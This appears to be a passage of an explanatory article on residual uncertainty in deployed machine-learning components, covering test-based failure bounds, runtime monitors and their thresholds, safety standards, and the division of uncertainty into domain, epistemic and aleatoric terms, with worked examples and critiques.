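# Domain, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deployed machine-learning systems, and the monitors proposed for each

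## Why uncertainty remains after development

Even after developers have built and tested a machine-learning component, some uncertainty remains about whether its outputs are correct. Every component in practical use has this residual uncertainty. It hardly matters in a film recommender, but it is a difficult safety problem in a car, an aircraft or a medical device. Engineers can use testing to estimate how often the component will err, but not to predict when.

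Ordinary development leaves errors in machine-learning models because of how people train and test them. One response is a runtime monitor, which watches a component's inputs, internal states or outputs in operation and can reject a prediction. A proposal from safety engineering assigns separate monitors to three sources of the remaining uncertainty: the input may come from conditions that the training data did not cover, the model may not have learned enough, or the input may not settle the answer.

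### Training and testing a classifier

A car might classify the road signs its camera sees with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its developers set those parameters by supervised learning, which Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) define in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* as learning from inputs that come with their correct outputs. Here the inputs are photographs of signs, each labelled by a person with the sign's name. A training program runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for the whole collection many times.

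Nobody writes down that a stop sign has eight sides. Any regularity in the photographs that lowers the error can end up in the parameters, including some that the developers would have struck out had they known. (If nearly all the stop signs in the collection stand at junctions, a junction in the background may come to count as evidence of a stop sign.)

Given a photograph, the network outputs a score for each kind of sign. A last step, the softmax, rescales the scores so that they are all positive and sum to one, for example 0.98 for "stop" and 0.01 each for "no entry" and "give way". The network predicts the kind of sign with the highest score.

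The developers then test the network on labelled photographs that they kept out of training. If it classifies 9,950 out of 10,000 correctly, its test accuracy is 99.5%.

The 99.5% figure describes the collection, where the developers can identify the 50 failures because they have the labels. On the road there are no labels, and the figure gives only an estimate of the chance that the camera will read the next sign correctly. Naveed and colleagues note that operators often lack the correct answers at runtime and so monitor proxies instead, such as changes in the statistics of the inputs. Such a proxy can show that something has changed, but not which sign the camera is about to get wrong.

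Developers can find many faults in ordinary software by inspecting it against a specification, but this mostly doesn't work for a neural network. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret sensor signals, explains that a model that learned from examples has no well-defined specification to check it against, and that engineers struggle to trace why it gave a particular answer. Developers also can't test every input. For a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, there are 256 to the power of 12,288 possible images, a number with almost 30,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are noise, but the ones that show a road sign are still far too many to test.

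Errors also occur on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the best classifier that Ferreira and colleagues cite misclassified about 9% of the test photographs, even though they came from the same source as the training data.

### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose the sign camera does better than that and gets through 3,000 tests without a single failure. How good is it?

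Let *p* be the probability that it fails on any one test, and assume that the tests are independent of each other. The probability of no failure in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of *p*. The usual convention is to rule out every value at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where

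(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With *n* = 3,000, the test bounds the failure rate at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

The bound allows a true failure rate anywhere from zero to one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, a car that passes 200 signs a day would misread one every five days on average, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars would misread 2,000 signs a day. The bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. If one failure occurs among the 3,000 tests, the bound rises to about 0.16%. If the developers then retrain the network to fix that failure, its parameters change, so strictly speaking it is a new function and the test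 count starts again from zero.

The frames may not be independent, because a camera films each sign repeatedly as the car approaches. 3,000 frames might show only 100 different signs, and the model tends to succeed or fail on all frames of the same sign in the same light. In the worst case, the developers have effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

The other assumption is that operating conditions resemble test conditions, which no amount of testing can ensure. In an invented example, the network misreads 5% of snow-covered signs and 0.05% of clean ones, and snow covers 1% of the signs in the test collection. The overall failure rate in testing is then about 0.1%. If a customer drives the car through a northern winter in which snow covers 20% of the signs, the failure rate rises to about 1%, ten times the test rate, even though the network is unchanged.

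Such a change can also happen slowly. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change over time in the distribution of the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The gradual spread of new sign designs would change the distribution of the inputs. If a change in the law gave an old sign a new meaning, the correct answer for that sign would change, and a network that still used the old meaning would be wrong even if the picture were sharp.

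### Doubt about the system and doubt about the argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, give this problem a more exact form. Their subject is the assurance argument, the reasoned case, with its evidence and its assumptions, that a developer puts together to justify confidence in a safety claim. They write the claim as a contract. For every input *i*,

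if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds,

where *M* is the model, *A* is a set of assumptions about where and how it operates, and *G* is the guarantee that its output must satisfy. For the sign camera, *A* might stipulate daylight, a clean lens and a distance under 50 metres, and *G* might require that the output name the sign correctly.

No realistic network satisfies such a contract for every input. Burton and Herd therefore require only that, given *A*, the probability that *G* holds meets an acceptance criterion, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. Nobody can fully characterise that weighting for something like urban traffic, so developers can only estimate the failure rate as the share of failures among the inputs they have sampled, counting every sample equally. In the snow example, the estimated rate was 0.1% and the actual rate was 1%.

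After development, uncertainty remains about both the system and the argument about it. The system may react unpredictably to inputs unlike those it learned from. It may also be unclear how far the estimated failure rate is from the actual one, and whether the reasoning that connects them holds, which Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty. Either kind of uncertainty can be high when the other is low. If a classifier fails on 2% of signs and its makers have excellent evidence for that figure, it makes many errors, but there is little doubt about how many. If the makers have tested a classifier on only 50 photographs, its owner cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%, even if the classifier would in fact never fail.

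The uncertainty that remains after development can be graded with a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. At the bottom is randomness in the world. Above that are statistical statements with their confidence intervals, then whether the evidence is complete, and at the top whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. The rule of three belongs only to the statistical level. Whether 3,000 photographs from one region represent the roads of a continent is a question for the upper levels. Another 3,000 photographs from the same region would narrow the confidence interval without answering that question.

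Burton and Herd want developers to keep refining the safety argument after deployment because some of the evidence it needs doesn't exist beforehand. During development, developers repeat data collection, training, evaluation and safety analysis until the argument looks sufficient. After release, a wider cycle begins, in which they use observations from operation to update the argument. If the observations confirm its assumptions, the operator may be able to loosen restrictions on where the system runs, after repeating the assurance process. If they contradict the assumptions, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the developers can construct an argument that accounts for the new knowledge.

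One can object that this makes the public carry the risk while the evidence comes in. Burton and Herd propose starting with tight restrictions on the environment and task, then lifting them step by step. They think a convincing safety argument may be possible when the environment and task are highly uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or when the environment and task are well understood but the system is not. If all of these are highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods. That conclusion is uncomfortable for self-driving cars in cities, although it is a reasoned judgement from a conceptual paper. The paper uses a pedestrian detector as its worked example and does not measure how much estimated and actual failure rates tend to differ.

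### Monitors, and what they compute

An assurance argument concerns a system's predictions as a whole, so a runtime monitor is still needed to deal with each new prediction. The word "monitoring" covers two rather different activities. Naveed and colleagues treat it as an extension of testing into operation, and much of the monitoring they describe involves collecting data from a running system, computing metrics and alerting engineers, who then repair the model. The safety monitors surveyed by Ferreira and colleagues must act immediately on a single prediction, before the car uses it.

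The simplest monitor compares current conditions with the operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which a system is meant to work. Torens and Gupta (2025) list parameters an aviation ODD might contain, such as an altitude range, lighting, rain, snow and fog, a geographical boundary, or a restriction to the hours between 10 am and 2 pm. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also uses the ODD during development, as the framework for selecting and preparing training data.

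A clock and a rain sensor can easily check conditions such as time of day and rain. They cannot detect a sticker across the middle of a speed-limit sign, yet such a sign, seen at noon in good weather, is well inside the operational design domain (ODD). Ferreira and colleagues find that monitoring inputs alone works well where the developers have defined the ODD clearly and the model is reliably right inside it. In other cases, they favour monitors that use information from the specific model.

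The most obvious thing to draw on is the list of softmax scores. A common summary of such a list is its entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The scores 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16 bits. The scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three outcomes. A monitor might reject any prediction whose entropy exceeds 1 bit.

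This monitor is only as reliable as the scores it uses. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the predictions it scores at 0.9 are correct. If only 70% are, it is overconfident. The softmax does not prevent this, since it is a way of rescaling numbers, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. Neural networks often give wrong answers with high scores. An error with a score of 0.98 has low entropy, so the monitor does not flag it.

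A monitor needs scores that differ between right and wrong predictions, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence score of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the wrong 5%.

### Missed errors, false alarms and the threshold

Most monitors give each prediction a score, which is higher when the prediction looks less trustworthy, and reject the prediction if its score is above a threshold. A monitor can accept a wrong prediction, which is a missed error, or reject a correct one, which is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold gives fewer missed errors but more false alarms.

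Suppose the sign camera makes 10,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. An invented but quite respectable monitor might behave like this at three settings:

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 60 | 50 | 44% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 5% |

The right setting depends on how serious the consequences of a missed error and a false alarm are, which in turn depends on the car and the road.

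To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions rejected as the threshold moves through all its values. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher number from the monitor than a randomly chosen correct one. A monitor that assigns numbers at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Joining the three settings in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94.

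Despite the high AUROC, six in seven rejections at the middle setting are false alarms, because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. The AUROC does not account for this imbalance. When the two groups differ greatly in size, Ferreira and colleagues recommend using the area under the precision-recall curve instead, where precision is the share of rejections that were errors and recall is the share of errors caught. Another measure in their survey is the share of errors caught when the threshold is set so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. For the monitor in the table, this share is 80%, as shown in the middle row.

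All of these figures are test results, so they are subject to the limits of testing. Burton and Herd examine the case for a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs and conclude that experiments can show how the monitor performs under set conditions, but the hard part is justifying those conditions. Unfamiliar inputs are rare and difficult to define, and developers cannot easily tell which of the model's errors came from unfamiliarity.

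### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting a prediction improves safety only if the system then uses a fallback, such as handing over to a person or stopping safely. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the simplest and most common fallback is to switch to a more basic control program that doesn't use the suspect component. Such a program is often hard to design for systems that depend on cameras, so the default becomes a human driver or an emergency brake. Both can be dangerous, because a driver may have no time to react and braking hard on a motorway may cause a crash. A false alarm creates these risks without any safety benefit.

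Less drastic fallbacks include consulting a backup sensor or giving a less specific but still useful answer, such as "vehicle" when the classifier is uncertain between "car" and "truck". The sign camera could keep using the last speed limit it identified with high confidence. The operator can also store the rejected images for labelling and retraining. This doesn't help on the current journey, but it provides the evidence from operation that Burton and Herd want.

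The survey recommends evaluating a monitor as part of the whole system because errors differ so much in their consequences. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive no differently, but one that misses a pedestrian may kill someone. The survey also cites a comparison in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had not.

### Standards and guidance in late 2026

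Regulators and standards bodies have accepted that some risk remains after development. Most of what they have written about machine learning is still advisory or in draft.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any part failing, when a condition on the road exposes a limitation in the system's design. According to Burton and Herd, the standard requires an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as an accident rate, and has developers find as many of the dangerous conditions as they can so that few unknown ones remain. They name it as the basis for ISO/PAS 8800, a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that was still in development when they wrote. *Characterisation of AI*, from the British nuclear regulator ONR, lists ISO/PAS 8800 as since published, with the date 2024.

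Across industries, the main reference is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469 that describes risk factors and methods. It covers the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, which amounts to a monitor with a fallback. BSI, the British standards body, lists control and mitigation measures among the report's topics, and says a successor is needed because existing cross-industry safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI. The successor, TS 22440, is a series with the same title. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 in its entry *Artificial intelligence* as setting requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples of application and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

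Aviation has the most detailed public guidance of the three, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA lists uncertainties particular to machine learning among the challenges to address and makes safety risk mitigation one of four building blocks. EASA does not present the paper as definitive guidance but may refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal extends the scope to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

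Formal rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal was due to follow in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) advised them to ask applicants for evidence of performance within a declared operational domain, and to ask how applicants will detect and manage degraded performance, drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An applicant whose fallback is a handover to the pilot has to show that the pilot's role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operation.

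## The division into domain, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A prediction from the sign camera can be doubtful for several reasons, and a developer would respond to each of them differently.

Domain uncertainty is uncertainty about whether an input comes from the conditions represented in the training data. For example, a picture may show a sign covered in snow when every training photograph shows a clean one. This uncertainty concerns only the picture, so someone could assess it without knowing what any sign means or which network will process the picture.

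Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data or a better model could reduce. It arises when a picture is of a familiar kind but the training examples don't settle how to classify it. For example, if the training set has only four photographs of a tram-crossing sign, two networks can fit all four and still disagree about a fifth.

Then there are pictures that don't contain the answer. Suppose a branch hides the first digit of a speed limit and only the 0 shows, so that the limit could be 30, 50 or 80. If those limits account for 50%, 30% and 20% of such signs, a perfect network would output scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and further training could not improve on them. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the correct answer that remains once the available input is known. (A map might settle the limit, but then the available input would be a different one.)

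"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin for a dice player and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. Neither word has a precise definition, according to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), because it is unclear what counts as knowledge or as reducible. *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023), written with safety engineering in mind, proposes to standardise the usage with a formula called the DEA factorisation. It splits a single probability into terms and ties domain, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to one term each.

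### From four kinds to three

Brando's thesis, *Aleatoric Uncertainty Modelling in Regression Problems using Deep Learning* (2022), lists four ways an inference can go wrong. The measuring instruments may be inaccurate, past experience may be unrepresentative, the model may be too simple, or the available information may not determine the outcome. The 2023 paper covers similar problems using two distinctions: whether the uncertainty is about the data or the model, and whether anyone could reduce it.

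| | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The new input may come from outside the training conditions | The measurements of the input are noisy |
| Model | Several models are compatible with the training data | The input does not settle the answer |

In one common usage, "epistemic" covers both cells in the left column and "aleatoric" covers both in the right, so each word refers to two different things. Brando and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that noise in the inputs is negligible, which leaves the top right cell empty, and by applying the distinction between reducible and irreducible only to the model row. "Epistemic" then refers only to the bottom left cell and "aleatoric" only to the bottom right. They call the top left cell "domain uncertainty", a name taken from earlier work.

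The entries in the reducible column depend on circumstances. Brando and colleagues point out that better instruments, more data or a more suitable family of models could in theory reduce much of the uncertainty, but limits of time and money often prevent this. For example, a developer who can't afford a second camera has to treat uncertainty about the hidden digit as irreducible.

Ignoring noise in the inputs probably matters little for a camera. If the input is the recorded image rather than the scene, the grain in a night-time photograph is part of the input. Grain that makes two signs indistinguishable adds to the aleatoric uncertainty, and grain much heavier than in the training photographs adds to the domain uncertainty.

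The assumption is riskier when developers train a model on precise laboratory measurements and then run it on a cheap sensor. Each noisy reading can fall well inside the range of the training data and so not look unusual. Models trained on the precise readings would also agree with each other and give confident answers. None of the three remaining kinds would then account for the error.

### Deriving the formula

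The letter *X* stands for the information available to the model and *Y* for the answer that depends on it. To the right of a vertical bar, which reads "given", the two letters stand for the training inputs and their labels. A new input is *x*∗, a possible answer to it is *y*∗, and *M* is one candidate model. The starting point is the probability of meeting this input together with this answer, given the training data:

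*p*(*x*∗, *y*∗ | *X*, *Y*).

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that two things occur together is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Hence

*p*(*x*∗, *y*∗ | *X*, *Y*) = *p*(*x*∗ | *X*, *Y*) · *p*(*y*∗ | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*).

The first factor describes which pictures the camera will encounter. Brando and colleagues drop *Y* from it without further argument, leaving *p*(*x*∗ | *X*). This makes the mild assumption that, given the training pictures, their labels add no information about which pictures the camera will encounter.

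The second factor is the probability of the answer given the input, but nobody knows which model describes that relation correctly. The law of total probability allows one to average over all the candidates, weighting each by how probable it is:

*p*(*y*∗ | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*) = ∫ *p*(*M* | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*) · *p*(*y*∗ | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*, *M*) d*M*.

The integral sign means a weighted average over the whole family of models under consideration. With a handful of models it is an ordinary sum. Putting the pieces together gives the DEA factorisation:

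*p*(*x*∗, *y*∗ | *X*, *Y*) = *p*(*x*∗ | *X*) · ∫ *p*(*M* | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*) · *p*(*y*∗ | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*, *M*) d*M*.

Domain uncertainty corresponds to *p*(*x*∗ | *X*), which measures how common inputs like the new input *x*∗ are among the training inputs *X*. A low value means high domain uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is represented by *p*(*M* | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*), which assigns weights to models, and the integral around it. It is low when the training data leave nearly all the weight on one model, and high when they leave it spread over models that give different answers for *x*∗. The paper identifies a model by its hyper-parameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different networks, so in practice it makes sense to treat each trained network as a separate *M*.

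Aleatoric uncertainty is represented by *p*(*y*∗ | *x*∗, *X*, *Y*, *M*), the probability that one fixed model assigns to each possible answer. To provide this term, a model must output a distribution over answers. A model that outputs only "50" for the half-hidden speed limit doesn't show how likely 30 or 80 is.

Most of this is standard. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, write the usual Bayesian prediction as almost the same integral, except that their weights on the models depend only on the training data, not on *x*∗. The difference hardly matters, because by Bayes' rule the new input could change the weights only if some models made that input more likely than others did. A model that describes only how answers depend on inputs doesn't assign probabilities to the inputs themselves, so an unlabelled picture doesn't change the weights.

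The added term is the factor in front of the integral. An ordinary classifier computes only something like the integral. Its scores sum to one for every input, whether the picture shows a stop sign, a cat or random noise, so the sum doesn't show how unusual the picture is. Malinin and Gales had already separated a third kind of uncertainty for this reason, though they placed its term inside the integral.

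Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network. Malinin and Gales explain that engineers approximate it by sampling models and averaging their outputs. One way is to use an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task.

### A one-dimensional illustration

Brando and colleagues illustrate the three terms on a small data set with one input, ranging from 0 to 1, and one numerical answer. The whole problem fits on a two-dimensional graph, with the input on the horizontal axis and the answer on the vertical axis.

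For domain uncertainty, they shade the background by the density of the training inputs, which are sparse between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.8 and 1.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they train an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts only the conditional median, the value with half of the answers above it and half below for a given input. Since each network outputs a single value, any difference between them reflects disagreement about the model. The networks hardly differ between 0.2 and 0.4, even though the data there are sparse, because the points on either side make the shape of the curve clear and all the networks fill the gap in a similar way.

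Between 0.4 and 0.6 the answers vary widely for the same input, and the networks agree there too. Scattered answers can still have a well-defined median, and networks with enough examples will find it. To show the scatter, Brando and colleagues use another model, UMAL, which learns a full distribution of answers for each input. It can represent lopsided distributions and ones with several peaks. According to UMAL, the answers vary most between 0 and 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, and between 0.8 and 1.

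So the three measurements give different results on this data set. An ensemble of median predictors would give no warning in either of the first two intervals, although the first has little data and the second has no single right answer.

The agreement between 0.4 and 0.6 depends on the median being well defined. If half the answers for some input were near 1 and half near 9, every value between the two groups would be a median, and networks could learn quite different ones however many training examples they had. Their disagreement would then look epistemic, although the distribution of the answers would be causing it.

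It is also unclear how far the pattern carries over to images. Brando and colleagues warn that when inputs have many dimensions, ensemble members may disagree in sparse regions instead of agreeing. They add that a naively built ensemble is not guaranteed to disagree more where the data are sparser.

Their position paper leaves the implementation details to an extended version. They don't specify how to estimate *p*(*x*∗ | *X*) for a photograph or how to weight the members of an ensemble, and they don't test whether any of the three quantities is higher on predictions that turn out wrong. The derivation shows that the three terms multiply to the joint probability for any distribution that meets the assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether estimates of the terms would make good monitors.

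### Two predictions with the same joint value

Brando and colleagues consider it an advantage that the formula combines all the uncertainty into a single number, which a system could use, for example, to decide when a person should intervene. A small calculation shows a problem with using a single number.

Sort the sign camera's pictures into a finite number of types, so that *p*(*x*∗) is the share of training pictures of the same type as the new one. Suppose the new picture belongs to a type that makes up 2% of the training collection. Two models with equal weight give "stop" a probability of 0.9 and 0.3. The joint value for "stop" is

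0.02 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012.

Another picture belongs to a type that makes up 20% of the collection, and both models give "stop" a probability of 0.06. Its joint value is

0.20 × (0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.06) = 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.012.

The first picture is of an uncommon type, and the models disagree about it. Collecting and labelling more pictures like it would probably help, and until then the car might hand over to the driver. The second picture is of a common type and the models agree, so more pictures like it would probably change little. An engineer can't tell from the number 0.012 which response is appropriate.

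The prediction for the second picture may not even be uncertain. Both models might give "no entry" a probability of 0.94, in which case they are confident and the value for "stop" is low because "stop" is the wrong answer. Or they might spread the remaining 0.94 evenly over sixteen other signs, at just under 0.06 each, in which case the prediction is highly uncertain. The entropy of the scores is about 0.3 bits in the first case and 4.1 bits in the second, but the joint value for "stop" is the same. A monitor would have to use the value for the predicted answer or, better, the whole list of scores.

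Thresholding the joint value also doesn't order predictions sensibly. If both models are 99% sure about a picture of the 2% type, the joint value is 0.0198. If both are split evenly between two signs on a picture of the 20% type, it is 0.10. A monitor that rejects everything below 0.05 would therefore reject the 99% prediction and accept the 50% one.

The size of the first factor also depends on how finely one sorts the pictures. If an engineer divides "signs in rain" into light rain and heavy rain, in equal shares, *p*(*x*∗) halves for each of those pictures, although the camera and the road have not changed. The problem is worse with unsorted images, because the first factor is then a probability density, which depends on the units of measurement and takes extreme values for something as large as an image.

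For instance, a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 channel values. If a density model needs on average 3 bits to encode each value, the first factor contributes about 37,000 bits to the logarithm of the joint value. Changing the classifier's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 changes that logarithm by only 1.6 bits. Two ordinary images whose log densities differ by 1% are about 370 bits apart, so the first factor would far outweigh the classifier's contribution. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes more generally that measures based on density and on prediction error typically have different scales, which makes them harder to use together.

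These are objections to multiplying the terms back together, not to the algebra of the factorisation. A monitor that kept the three quantities separate, each with its own threshold, would avoid most of them.

### The missing measure of spread

Domain uncertainty is easy to separate from the other two because its term is outside the integral. The epistemic and aleatoric terms are both inside it, and averaging over the models removes the information needed to tell them apart.

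In the first calculation, the two models gave "stop" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the integral came to 0.6. It would also have come to 0.6 if both models had given 0.6. In the first case one of the models must be badly wrong, while in the second both outputs indicate that the picture is ambiguous. Malinin and Gales describe the general problem for ensembles, which is that the entropy of the averaged prediction shows that there is uncertainty but not where it comes from. Identifying the source also requires a measure of the spread between the members.

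Variance is a simple measure of total uncertainty. The answer scores 1 if the sign is a stop sign and 0 if it isn't. If the probability of "stop" is *q*, the variance of the score is *q*(1 − *q*), so the averaged prediction of 0.6 has a variance of 0.24. This total always equals the average of the models' own variances plus the variance between their predictions. Engineers use the first part as the aleatoric estimate and the second as the epistemic estimate.

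| Predictions for "stop" | Total variance | Average within models | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The last column separates the two cases, but it doesn't appear in the DEA factorisation. The factorisation shows where epistemic uncertainty enters a prediction but doesn't give a score for it, so one has to calculate the score from the individual models. Brando and colleagues do this in their illustration, where they shade the background by the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions.

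*Position*, a later paper by Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando from the same line of work, makes the stronger claim that the joint distribution of inputs and answers, given the training data, fully encapsulates all sources of uncertainty. With the whole distribution, and not just its value at a single point, one can sum over all the answers to recover the domain term, then divide by that term to recover the averaged prediction. But one cannot recover the 0.9 and the 0.3 from their average of 0.6. The claim is therefore right about the total uncertainty and the domain part of it, but splitting the rest into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty requires information that the joint distribution does not contain. *Position* itself describes those two as inherently difficult to disentangle.

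### Rare inputs and changed rules

A low domain term does not mean that the prediction is wrong. A stop sign photographed in front of a circus tent may be unlike anything in the training collection and still be perfectly easy to read. Rejecting it would be a false alarm. The interval between 0.2 and 0.4 in the illustration may be a case of this kind, with few data and a curve that is easy to guess. (It may also be a case of several networks making the same wrong guess. Without data from the interval there is no way to find out.)

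A low domain term shows that the other two estimates are less well supported. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* restricts aleatoric uncertainty to inputs from the training distribution, on the grounds that the probability of an answer given the input has no meaning elsewhere. Given a picture of a cat, a speed-limit classifier will still output probabilities such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but they don't describe any real mixture of speed limits. This suggests that a monitor should check the domain first and rely on the other two scores only if the input passes, an order that multiplying the terms obscures.

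The domain term also misses drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers, such as when a new law changes the meaning of an old sign. The sign looks the same, so *p*(*x*∗ | *X*) stays high. Every model learned the old meaning, so the ensemble agrees and each model is confident. All three terms therefore indicate that a wrong prediction is safe, because they all depend on training data that are out of date. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines domain shift in terms of this relation and classes it as epistemic, so its use of "domain" covers a failure that the DEA domain term cannot detect.

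### Reading the dominant kind

Brando and colleagues suggest that developers identify which kind of uncertainty dominates and use that to draw conclusions about the whole problem. They don't say how to compare a density with a spread between models, so deciding which kind dominates is a matter of judgement. Their three inferences are also not equally sound.

If domain uncertainty dominates, they infer that anomalies are frequent in the test phase, perhaps because the distribution of inputs has changed since training. This is sound as long as the anomalies really are frequent. If 1% of the training pictures show snow, a single snow-covered sign doesn't show that conditions have changed. If 20 of the last 100 signs were snow-covered, conditions have almost certainly changed.

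In their view, uncertainty that is mostly aleatoric indicates that the inputs omit variables that matter for the task. A model that outputs a single answer would then conceal something important, as with the hidden digit. The remedy would be another source of information, such as a map. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) also lists additional features as something that may help, but adds a more flexible family of models as a second remedy.

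That second remedy is hard to reconcile with the remaining inference. Brando and colleagues think that when epistemic uncertainty dominates, the family of models may be too restrictive or may have a notable model bias, a systematic error that all the models share. But models that share an error agree with each other. For example, straight lines fitted to enough points on a curve will be nearly identical and equally wrong. The weights in the formula cover only the chosen family, so they can't reflect the possibility that the right model lies outside it.

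In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) generated artificial data from a known curve that is hard to learn at low inputs, where the answers have almost no random noise, and easy to learn at high inputs, where the noise is large. They trained an ensemble of networks, each of which predicted a mean and a variance. At low inputs the networks missed the true curve because of regularisation, which restrains training to stop a network from memorising its examples. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore have been high in this region and aleatoric uncertainty close to zero. Instead, the networks disagreed little, which made the epistemic estimate low, and the aleatoric estimate was too high.

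A network learns its variance from the gaps between its predictions and the training answers, and it has no way to separate the noise in those gaps from its own error. If the true noise has a variance of 0.01 and the prediction is always off by 0.5, the learned variance is about 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from the network's error.

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that existing epistemic estimates leave out both the limits of the model family and the bias from training, the two causes that Brando and colleagues would infer from a high epistemic score. The evidence comes from a regression problem with one input, and the effect may be weaker in other settings, but the argument about shared errors doesn't depend on the example. A developer who trusted an estimate of mostly aleatoric uncertainty might buy a second sensor when the network only needed looser regularisation.

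## Other classifications and where they disagree

Safety engineers and statisticians have proposed several other ways to classify the uncertainty in a model's predictions. Some of the differences between these classifications are in terminology, while others affect which monitor a developer would install.

### Scope, data quality and model fit

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a scheme with three nested layers that Kläs and Vollmer proposed the same year. The core is model fit, which covers the errors a model makes even on good data of the kind it was built for. The next layer is data quality, the additional uncertainty when conditions are poor, such as when a picture is dark or out of focus. The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the model is running within its intended scope. One of Kläs's examples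 of a scope is all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as passenger cars perceived them in 2016.

Suppose the sign camera misreads 0.5% of clean pictures and 3% of pictures taken in fog. Data quality then accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the error rate in fog. If the car is 98% likely to be inside its scope, and one assumes that every prediction outside it is wrong, the chance of an error on a foggy sign is

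0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0494,

or about 5%. The pessimistic assumption is reasonable because, as Kläs points out, test results give no statistical guarantee outside the scope.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty don't have layers of their own in Kläs's scheme. Kläs divides a model's error into bias, variance and irreducible error. More training data can reduce the variance, and a more complex model can reduce the bias but increases the variance. All three belong to the model-fit layer, so a developer can estimate the error rate without separating them. Later work at Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where Kläs works, builds on the scheme with a "wrapper" that adds an uncertainty estimate to a finished model.

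### What the developers' model leaves out

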